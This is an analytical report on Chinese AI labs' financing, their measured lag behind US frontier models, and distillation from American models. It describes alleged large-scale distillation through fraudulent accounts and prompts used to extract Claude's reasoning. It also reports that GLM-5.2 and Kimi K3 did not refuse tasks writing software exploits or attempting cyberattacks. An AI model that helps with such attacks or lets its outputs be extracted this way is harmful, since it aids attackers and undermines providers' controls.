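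The supply of chips makes the half-year target look ambitious. Huawei allocated 16,000 Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, according to ChinaTalk's reading of the transcript. Meituan said it used more than three times as many chips for LongCat-2.0, though the 950 is a newer chip. Liang also reportedly said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If so, DeepSeek can still buy more compute, but some of it would come through routes that the export controls are meant to close.

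The transcript is less clear about data. Liang says that DeepSeek can't afford as much expert labelling as American labs, and that half of its core researchers are labelling data themselves. Later in the same meeting, he says that the existing capital is enough to expand as fast as possible and that labelling is mainly a matter of time. He may have been talking about the period before the round in the first answer and the period after it in the second. If the later answer is right, extra money would not speed up labelling.

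### Revenue and capital across the labs

DeepSeek had very little revenue when investors valued it at $54 billion. The Information reported that the company made a net loss from January to July 2026 on revenue of about 475 million yuan ($71 million), ten times its revenue for all of 2025. The Information also reported that DeepSeek's annualised revenue, projected from recent sales, reached $400 million to $500 million in July and $1 billion in September.

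DeepSeek's annualised revenue of $400 million in July works out to about $33 million a month, nearly half of its total for the first seven months. Either sales rose sharply that summer, or the annualised figure is based on an unusually good week or two.

ChinaTalk cites a February 2025 analysis by DeepSeek that put R1's theoretical daily income at $562,027, assuming that every user paid the full price. At that rate, R1 would have brought in $205 million in a year, but DeepSeek's reported revenue for all of 2025 was only about $7 million.

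虎嗅网's estimates of annualised revenue in August for three Chinese labs, and for OpenAI and Anthropic, are more informative when compared with the capital each group had raised. The Chinese total below covers capital raised from January to August 2026. The American total includes only the two large rounds that Semafor reported in June, $122 billion for OpenAI and $65 billion for Anthropic.

| | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot | OpenAI and Anthropic |
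|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | $19.5 billion | $187 billion |
| Annualised revenue, August 2026 | just over $2 billion | over $100 billion |
| Capital per dollar of annualised revenue | about $10 | about $2 |

The American labs had raised about ten times as much as the three Chinese labs and were bringing in about fifty times as much revenue. Relative to revenue, the Chinese labs had therefore raised about five times as much from investors. By the end of October, DeepSeek's second round and Z.ai's September sales had roughly doubled the total raised by the Chinese labs, to about $40 billion.

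The revenue figure for the American labs was probably too high. In October Axios reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated in September, which counted sales through partners in full. If the August total used the same method, the two labs' combined revenue was about $80 billion. That lowers the revenue ratio to forty to one, which barely changes the comparison.

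虎嗅网 warns that if the Chinese labs' revenue doesn't catch up with their spending, their high valuations will make it harder to raise more.

### Why DeepSeek took the money when it did

Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot seem to have always wanted investors' money and to have taken it as soon as they could. This is only partly true of DeepSeek. Liang looked for venture capital in 2023, without success. But after R1 made the company famous in January 2025, he could almost certainly have raised a great deal, and he waited 15 months. People close to Liang told Zhou that he saw venture capital as a burden that would affect the company's strategic judgement.

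Three people familiar with Liang's thinking gave The Information a more specific reason for the change. In April Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit weaknesses in software. By Dina's account, Liang concluded that matching such models would take far more data and compute than DeepSeek could afford. If so, DeepSeek kept up on its own money until its founder thought it no longer could, as the acceleration claim would predict, and perhaps the necessity claim too.

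If the three people are right, this is good evidence of what Liang believed, but weaker evidence that he was correct. He invested about $3 billion of his own money, which makes his belief more convincing than a chief executive's usual complaint about resources, though the investment also protected his control. Mythos can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek was advertising jobs at Ulanqab by mid-April and a data centre takes more than a few days to plan.

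The way the second round grew also supports the view that DeepSeek expected to use the money. Press reports put the company's value before the new money at about $75 billion, and it stayed there while the round doubled from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan. When investors offer more money than a company planned to raise, it can charge a higher price or sell more shares, and DeepSeek sold more shares. At that valuation, raising 50 billion yuan would have given the new investors about 9% of the company, and raising 105.5 billion gave them 17%. Existing owners who didn't need the cash would have had little reason to give up the extra 8%.

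Another possible reason for the flat price is that $75 billion was the most investors would pay, given that Z.ai's shares were falling steeply that autumn. In that case, the larger round shows only that DeepSeek accepted the money investors offered.

### Patient money or a speculative bet

The other reading is that this was patient or strategic capital, because investors hoping for a quick profit would not normally accept a five-year wait and no vote, especially in a company whose founder tells them that research comes before revenue. Liang also reportedly told investors that if artificial general intelligence made up 20% of the economy, a company that wanted 5% would lose to one that wanted 1%, which would in turn lose to one content with 0.1%.

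Many of the backers had business reasons to invest in DeepSeek besides the return on its shares. CATL sells power equipment to data centres, phone and car makers need models for their products, and the telecom companies can sell computing to DeepSeek's customers. These backers might have invested even if they expected a mediocre return.

But the terms are less restrictive than they look. Venture capitalists often wait five years or more for a start-up to list, so the lock-up adds little to their usual wait unless DeepSeek lists early. It was preparing to do so and might file by the end of 2026, though the leak reportedly delayed the plan. China's economy produces roughly 140 trillion yuan a year, so even Liang's modest ambition of 0.1% of that would be about 20 times DeepSeek's annualised revenue in September.

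The price is the main reason to count most of this money as speculative. Investors paid 76 times annualised revenue in October, and over 100 times in June, for a company that was losing money. That makes sense only if they expected enormous growth or valued something other than profit. The state fund and some of the industrial companies probably did value something else, but that is harder to believe of venture capital firms such as IDG Capital and Monolith. The lock-up doesn't rule out speculation, because speculators can be patient.

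The claim that the money followed DeepSeek's success is much more secure. *DeepSeek raises more than €10bn in new funding round* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Bloomberg linked the rise in demand for the second round to the praised launch of DeepSeek's latest model. R1 came out 17 months before the first round closed, and V4-Pro about two months before. Outside investors therefore didn't fund any of the models that made DeepSeek an example of a lab doing without outside investment. V4-Pro extends that record to a second generation after V3, which strengthens the case against the claim that frontier competition needs abundant speculative capital.

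Since June 2026, DeepSeek has no longer been an example of a lab without speculative capital, but it is too early to tell from its record whether such capital speeds a lab up. On 17 October it released V4.1-Flash, which it said beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but this was an update to the smaller V4 model, and the new money probably contributed little to it. DeepSeek's next much larger model will be a better test, especially if it is released before the data centre opens.

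## How far behind the leaders the Chinese labs are

DeepSeek, Moonshot and the other Chinese labs are evidence against the claim that frontier competition needs abundant speculative capital only if they were within about a year of the frontier. Estimates of their lag in 2026 range from about six weeks to eight months. Much of that spread comes from differences in what people measured and how.

### Ways to measure a lag

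Nearly all published figures measure a backward-looking lag, which is the time since the leaders first reached the follower's current level. A forward-looking lag is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' present level. The two are equal only if both sides keep improving at the same pace.

Looking back is hard because models come out weeks or months apart and a follower's score seldom matches an earlier leader's exactly. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to handle this. The first is to count from the last leading model that scored lower than the follower, which overstates the lag. The second is to count from the first leading model that scored higher, which understates it. The third is to fit smooth lines to each country's scores and measure the time between them. This uses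 more data and shows whether the gap is closing, but it hides a sudden leap by one lab.

The estimated lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better. If a lab releases a model that is 60 days behind, and four months later releases another that is also 60 days behind, its lag averages 120 days between the releases and reaches 180 just before the second. Estimates made at a launch therefore understate the follower's average lag.

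### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Each model has one number for its capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise around that point:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

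On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, and one at 155 should score 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120, the two stronger models would both score over 99%, so the results would be almost useless for telling which is better. Software adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

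Nobody has to choose how much each benchmark counts toward the ECI, and a model can get a score without taking every test. But the method assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at mathematics gets a score somewhere in between, which describes neither skill well.

According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. At that rate, a one-point rise takes about 26 days.

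### The record up to the end of 2025

American companies have made every frontier model since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

The lag can grow quickly, as it did in the second half of 2025 on Epoch AI's scores. In July, an update to Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 144.0 in late March, so Qwen3 was between three and four months behind. Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 came out later but scored no higher, at between 144.6 and 145.3. When V3.2 came out on 1 December, o3 was seven and a half months old and no Chinese model had clearly passed it.

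The scores are too uncertain to rank those four Chinese models. Qwen3's score could plausibly be anywhere from 141.9 to 148.4, a range equal to almost six months of progress at the frontier.

### Kimi K3 on two scales

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trailed the leaders at its launch in July 2026 differed by a factor of more than three, depending on the index. It came third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI had not yet published an ECI score for it, so scaling01 calculated a score of 155.5 from the available benchmark results.

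| Lag of Kimi K3 at launch | Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| From the last leading model that scored lower | 1.6 months (Claude Opus 4.8) | 5.3 months (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| From the first leading model that scored higher | 1.2 months (Claude Fable 5) | 4.4 months (GPT-5.4 Pro) |
| Interpolated between the two | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| From trend lines for each country | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

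K3's uneven abilities are probably the main reason for the difference. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and K3 is strong at both. The ECI gives more credit for hard tests that few models pass, including FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on those problems.

To see how much this mattered, scaling01 also estimated that a model with K3's Intelligence Index result would normally get an ECI score of 158.3. K3's calculated score was almost three points lower, or about two and a half months of progress at the usual pace. That would account for more than half of the difference between the two lags. The calculation is rough, because the 90% range for K3's ECI score runs from 153.9 to 158.2, or nearly four months of progress.

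On individual tests, K3 ranged from first place to far behind.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena, front-end web development (rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest problems | about 39% | close to 90% for some |
| ExploitBench, number of 41 software flaws that the model used to run its own code | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | 17 | 28.5 |

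The first two rows come from The Decoder. The others come from the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* based its headline claim largely on rankings by Arena, the company behind Code Arena, where people vote on which answer they prefer. K3 had caught up in designing web pages, a large and profitable use of AI, but the claim doesn't hold for advanced mathematics or hacking.

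### What government testers found

Government tests of Chinese models have mostly found longer lags than the Intelligence Index suggests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was six months behind the leaders overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and it matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February in cybersecurity. CAISI used a method similar to Epoch AI's but added its own software test, PortBench, in which models have to rewrite a program in a different programming language. CAISI keeps the test private so that labs cannot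 train on it.

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (public science questions) | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software repairs) | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 looks level with the leaders on the science questions, mainly because every model scores close to the maximum. On PortBench, it scores about half as high as GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Z.ai had rated its programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. Z.ai may have tuned the model to well-known public tests, or PortBench may require longer stretches of work.

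CAISI is part of a government that wants American labs to stay ahead, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion. But it did try to get GLM-5.2 to perform as well as possible, using Z.ai's recommended settings, including a special prompt for the mathematics tests that raised scores by 5% to 10%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found similar results on hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on longer simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old Claude model on the short tasks, but on the long attacks it matched only one that was nearly seven months old. V4-Pro also did worse on the long attacks. UK AISI treats the long-attack results as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests.

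The combined estimate of four to seven months didn't include the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. On an Epoch AI test of spatial reasoning that uses photos of half-assembled IKEA furniture, open-weight models were about seven months behind. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag is a fair proxy for China's.

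### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot narrowed the gap again in October with K3.1 Pro, a version of K3 trained with much more reinforcement learning. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it scored 55 on the Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Artificial Analysis sometimes changes the tests in that index, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) therefore used the same company's Progress Index, which keeps a common scale. He measured the lag from the release of the first public closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of the open model's weights. By this method, K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. No better open model had come out by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

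Raschka's figure for K3 is 95 days, about twice the 1.5 months on the Intelligence Index. Raschka counts to the release of the weights instead of the launch, but that explains only 11 days of the difference. The rest comes from using a different index.

Other evidence is less favourable to K3.1 Pro. The ranking site Agent Arena measures how well models do in real users' sessions, using signs such as complaints and failed commands. After more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro ranked first among open models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026). On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro was three points behind the best closed models in October. By early December it was 11 to 12 points behind, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). New American models probably explain most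 of the change, though a revision of the index could also have contributed.

### Benchmarks that developers choose

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks of its own choosing. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. By scaling01's count, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks. None tested hacking, biology or very long texts, and none was a serious test of mathematics. Independent testers later found K3 well behind in mathematics and hacking.

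Independent indices only partly solve this problem, because labs know which public tests the indices use and can train for them. American labs can do the same, so the indices understate the Chinese labs' lag only if Chinese labs do it more. CAISI's PortBench result is some evidence that Z.ai did, but it covers one model and one test.

### Models that the leaders withhold

Published lags nearly always run from one public release to another. The time between the dates when the two labs actually had the models is:

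true lag = public lag + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Mythos Preview shows how long a leader can delay releasing a model. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of it from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April but gave it only to selected organisations. The public first got a model of about the same strength, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June, 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. If a Chinese lab had matched Fable 5 and released its model a month after finishing it, the true lag would have been about two and a half months longer than the public one.

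That is probably an extreme case, because Anthropic considered Mythos Preview unusually dangerous. Chinese labs also use their models internally before release, but they rarely disclose for how long. The correction almost certainly lengthens the lag, and in 2026 it may have added between a few weeks and three months.

K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index about two months after Fable 5.1 came out. In July, scaling01 had expected the American labs' unreleased models, including Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, to end talk of China catching up, but they had less effect than that.

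The forecast has also held up only moderately well. Extending the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 predicted that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. The predicted date for Moonshot alone was 23 December 2026. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by early November, and scaling01 put Fable 5 only one ECI point below Mythos Preview. So Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview in general ability a little earlier than predicted, though K3.1 Pro could still be well behind it at hacking.

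### Safety testing before release

American labs spend part of the delay before release on safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add another month to the gap. The release delay already includes that month, so adding it to the true lag again would count it twice.

American labs publish more about tests of their models' abilities and risks. Anthropic released a *system card*, a document that reports such tests, with Mythos Preview. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 two months later, it published no results on the model's hacking ability, its resistance to attackers who try to take over an agent, or whether it refuses dangerous requests. CAISI ran those tests itself. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than the American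 models did.

The safety group SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's result was not as bad, perhaps because many of its requests stated a harmful purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so a Chinese lab has less to gain from perfecting them than a lab that controls access to its model.

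Chinese labs became more careful later in the year. In August, Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro. It measured the model's ability to write working attacks and reduced that ability before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

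These delays were short compared with Anthropic's, but an extra month of testing would have increased K3.1 Pro's lag on the Progress Index only from about two months to three. Lighter testing therefore explains little of why the Chinese labs are so close to the leaders.

### Whether the lag has grown or shrunk

The safest comparisons are between estimates that one group made with one method.

| Estimate | Earlier | Later |
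|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability, on release of the weights | 130 days (DeepSeek R1, January 2025) | 95 days (K3, July 2026); 64 days (K3.1 Pro, November 2026) |
| CAISI, general ability | 8 months (V4-Pro, April 2026) | 6 months (GLM-5.2, June 2026) |
| UK AISI, hacking | 6–10 months (open models of January to September 2025) | 4–7 months (V4-Pro and GLM-5.2) |
| Epoch AI, average for open models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |

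Three of the four measures show a shorter lag. Epoch AI's averages show a longer one, but they cover the periods between releases as well as the releases themselves, and they end before K3. The lag at the launch of the best Chinese models probably shrank in 2026, while the average lag changed little. In cybersecurity, the lag may have grown again after April.

The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. At double the speed, a seven-month lag equals twice as many points. The Chinese labs have had to speed up just as much to keep the lag from growing, and until 2026 they did so without the billions they have raised since. This is a serious problem for the necessity claim, which predicts that the lag will pass a year and keep growing.

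K3.1 Pro is the first strong model that the new money could have helped pay for. It came out three months after Moonshot's July funding round, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits much of the improvement to more computing for reinforcement learning. The lag fell from 95 to 64 days, which fits the acceleration claim. But most of the fall since R1 came before the July round, and two models on one index are weak evidence of a trend.

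Several people expect the lag to grow. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie of Z.ai said in early 2026 that the gap might be widening. It gives American data centre construction and Chinese chip shortages as reasons to think so. In late November, after the US tightened its rules on overseas data centres, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, which would still be within the range of the past few years.

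### Whether following closely counts as racing

No Chinese lab has led the ECI since 2023, so one could argue that they are following the leaders rather than competing with them. Epoch AI suggests that the labs may have different goals. Some may prefer to sell a cheap model that is good enough, and might choose to stay a few months behind because matching the leaders would cost too much.

How much a lag matters depends on how fast the leaders are improving. scaling01 estimates that the length of software task a model can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader three months ahead can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long, and one seven months ahead about 3.4 times as long. That difference may not be worth a much higher price for ordinary office work, but it could be decisive for finding security flaws before an attacker does.

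A close follower also makes it riskier for the leaders to pause. If an American lab is three months ahead and pauses for three months, a Chinese lab that keeps improving at the same pace will catch up. The American lab therefore has a reason to hurry even if its rival has never been first, and in that sense the Chinese labs are clearly racing. But if the Chinese labs improve only because they have a leader to follow, they would slow down soon after the leader stopped, and the threat would be much weaker than a three-month lag suggests.

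## Invention, copying and distillation as sources of efficiency

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leaders on roughly a tenth of the compute. If training costs fall fourfold a year, as Patel and colleagues report, a tenfold compute gap should produce a lag of about 20 months, or less if the leaders' compute is also growing. Chinese labs have made up much of that lag, and the dependence explanation is that they did so by using what the leaders had paid to discover.

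In its April 2026 essay, Epoch AI considers three ways for a poorer lab to make up the difference. It can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' discoveries, or train on the outputs of their models. Each closes the gap only if it helps poor labs more than rich ones:

effective compute = compute × efficiency

If a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, a method that doubles the efficiency of both gives them 200 and 20 effective units, which leaves the gap at tenfold. A method that triples only the follower's efficiency gives the follower 30 effective units and cuts the gap to about 3.3 times.

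### Inventing better methods

A lab that is short of compute has a reason to take risks on methods that might save a lot of it. A leading lab loses more when an untried idea fails, because its training runs cost many times more. Epoch AI cites DeepSeek's compressed attention memory as one example of good research from a lab with little compute.

Some Chinese inventions mainly help labs with weaker hardware. DeepSeek's scheme for hiding delays in communication between its H800 chips would have saved much less for an American lab with fast connections. Work like this mostly narrows the part of the gap with American labs that export controls created.

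Rich labs probably have the larger advantages in research. Finding out whether a method still works in a big model takes big experiments. Rich labs also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning around $350,000 a year, about twice as much as DeepSeek's after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer (the standard network design). This record suggests that greater resources help, though some of those discoveries may not have needed unusual amounts of compute.

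Some methods also improve efficiency more in larger training runs, and Epoch AI gives the Transformer as an example. Suppose a new method doubles efficiency in a run of 10²⁴ FLOP and quadruples it in a run of 10²⁵. A poor lab doing the smaller run gets the equivalent of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a rich lab doing the larger one gets 4 × 10²⁵. The method helps both labs but widens the gap in effective compute from tenfold to twentyfold. A lab can't be sure which methods behave this way without testing them at several sizes.

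Chinese labs also publish much of what they find, so the leading labs can use it too. Epoch AI concludes that if invention favours any labs, it favours rich ones. That seems right for the gap in compute, but original Chinese work is still evidence against a strong version of the dependence explanation, because nobody else paid for it.

### Reproducing the leaders' discoveries

Besides reading their rivals' papers and hiring their staff, labs can benefit a great deal just from knowing that something is possible. After Google DeepMind showed in late 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew little more than the general design built a similar system within seven months. It scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half as much compute.

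Reasoning models spread in the same way after OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known example, but rich frontier labs copied o1 as well. Epoch AI reports hearsay that Anthropic did so in about two weeks.

Copying also saves less than it might seem to, as Z.ai's and MiniMax's heavy spending on experiments suggests. In one economic study that Epoch AI cites, a 10% rise in research spending by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's own market value by 2% to 3%. Market value is only loosely comparable to compute, but an effect of that size doesn't suggest that spillovers could make up for a tenfold gap.

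Much of the copying has been between Chinese labs. Moonshot took most of K2's design from DeepSeek-V3, and Meituan based LongCat-2.0's attention mechanism on another DeepSeek method. The dependence explanation is about American labs' discoveries, so not all of this copying is evidence for it.

### What distillation can save

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match all the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gives to possible next tokens. Companies that sell access to closed models don't provide all these probabilities. Chinese labs mostly train the student to predict answers written by the teacher instead, as Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

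A teacher model can also clean training data and grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS. The teacher runs on its provider's chips, so a lab that is short of chips gets some extra compute with every answer.

Distillation is the only one of the three sources of efficiency that clearly helps followers more than leaders. A frontier lab has no stronger outside model to learn from, although it can train on the outputs of its own unreleased models.

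The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train several smaller Qwen models. The scores are percentages on two mathematics tests and one test of difficult science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
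| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter model kept 95% of R1's score on MATH but only about 70% on the other two tests. How much compute distillation saves therefore depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given GPQA score several-fold, and the compute needed to reach a given MATH score by a factor of roughly 100 or more.

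Epoch AI also says this training used the teacher's full probabilities. But The Sequence (2026), a newsletter, describes plain training on about 800,000 written solutions, which agrees with DeepSeek's own account. The results are therefore more relevant to a lab that can only buy answers. Unlike such a lab, though, DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning, which was a big advantage.

There is little evidence on broader ability. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI distilled GPT-5-mini from GPT-5, which is probably several times larger, and people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only 56% of the time. Mini models often do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

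Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If "several" means three to five, the follower still has to make up a factor of two or three. Small student models can't absorb everything, and popular benchmarks can overstate a student's ability. The leaders can also withhold their best models, and a follower still has to do its own reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute.

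### The accusations

Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (12 February 2026) reported a memo in which OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China and said the labs had gone through resellers.

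Anthropic made larger accusations in September. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (Internazionale, 2026) gives the figure for Alibaba, and *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figure for Moonshot.

| Accusation | Lab | Exchanges with Claude | What the lab allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
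| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, programming, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | Programming agents and tool use |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million | Replies to its own customers' conversations, as training data |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million, May to July | Claude Opus outputs for training Qwen |

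Anthropic said it had traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and that details of Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also said it had detected MiniMax's distillation while it was under way, and that MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. These claims are specific, and it would embarrass Anthropic if they were wrong. But outsiders can't check them without Anthropic's logs, and the company has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these labs and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for export controls.

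Alibaba did not immediately respond to the September accusation. Chinese officials gave the country's fullest defence in July, at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu. They said that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing concrete, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

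The US government had taken up the issue by then. On 22 April a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models. The next day the White House accused groups based mainly in China, in a memorandum, of doing this on an industrial scale. In September US authorities also publicly accused Chinese companies of it.

### How much the labs gained

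A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Measuring the effect properly would mean training the same large model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this could cost.

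CNAS infers that distillation has a large effect because capable companies in a very competitive market put a lot of effort into it, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't help. It probably does help, but it is cheap enough that a modest improvement would have justified the price. Lambert estimates that Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges in the February accusation came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. At $25 per million, the price of output from Claude Opus 4.8, they would cost $4 million to $10 million, less than a tenth of what MiniMax alone spent on R&D compute in a year.

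Still, 150 billion tokens is a lot of data for distillation. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to distil R1. Lambert thinks 150 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect.

The labs that distilled most, by Anthropic's count, were not the ones closest to the frontier. Alibaba had over six times as many exchanges with Claude as Moonshot in the September figures, yet Moonshot made the stronger model that summer. DeepSeek had the fewest in February and released V4-Pro two months later. These counts cover only what Anthropic detected on its own models, so they can't rule out a large effect from distillation. But they make it hard to argue that access to Claude separated good Chinese labs from weaker ones.

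Claude Fable 5 came out only about a week before GLM-5.2 and five weeks before Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert concludes that Fable 5, as a teacher, probably had no effect on either model. Older Claude models could have influenced them as teachers.

### Hidden reasoning and reinforcement learning

Closed models no longer show their full reasoning, which is the most useful part for training a student model. Labs have tried to get around this. Anthropic said, for example, that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. Such an explanation may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, and it probably leaves out most of the false starts.

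Reinforcement learning is harder to copy. The student has to learn from its own attempts, and producing those attempts takes most of the compute. A teacher's answers help mainly at the start. DeepSeek's method, for example, needs at least one success among 16 attempts at a problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 1.6% chance of achieving this. If distilled examples raise its success rate to one in ten, the chance rises to 81%. A fairly small amount of copied data can therefore prevent much wasted computing.

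But a lab can manage without distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, notes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason with no examples from a teacher. A lab can also let its own model make many attempts, keep the correct ones and train on those. The essay argues that losing access to American models wouldn't hamper Chinese labs much, because the hard parts of reinforcement learning are building varied practice tasks and checking the results reliably.

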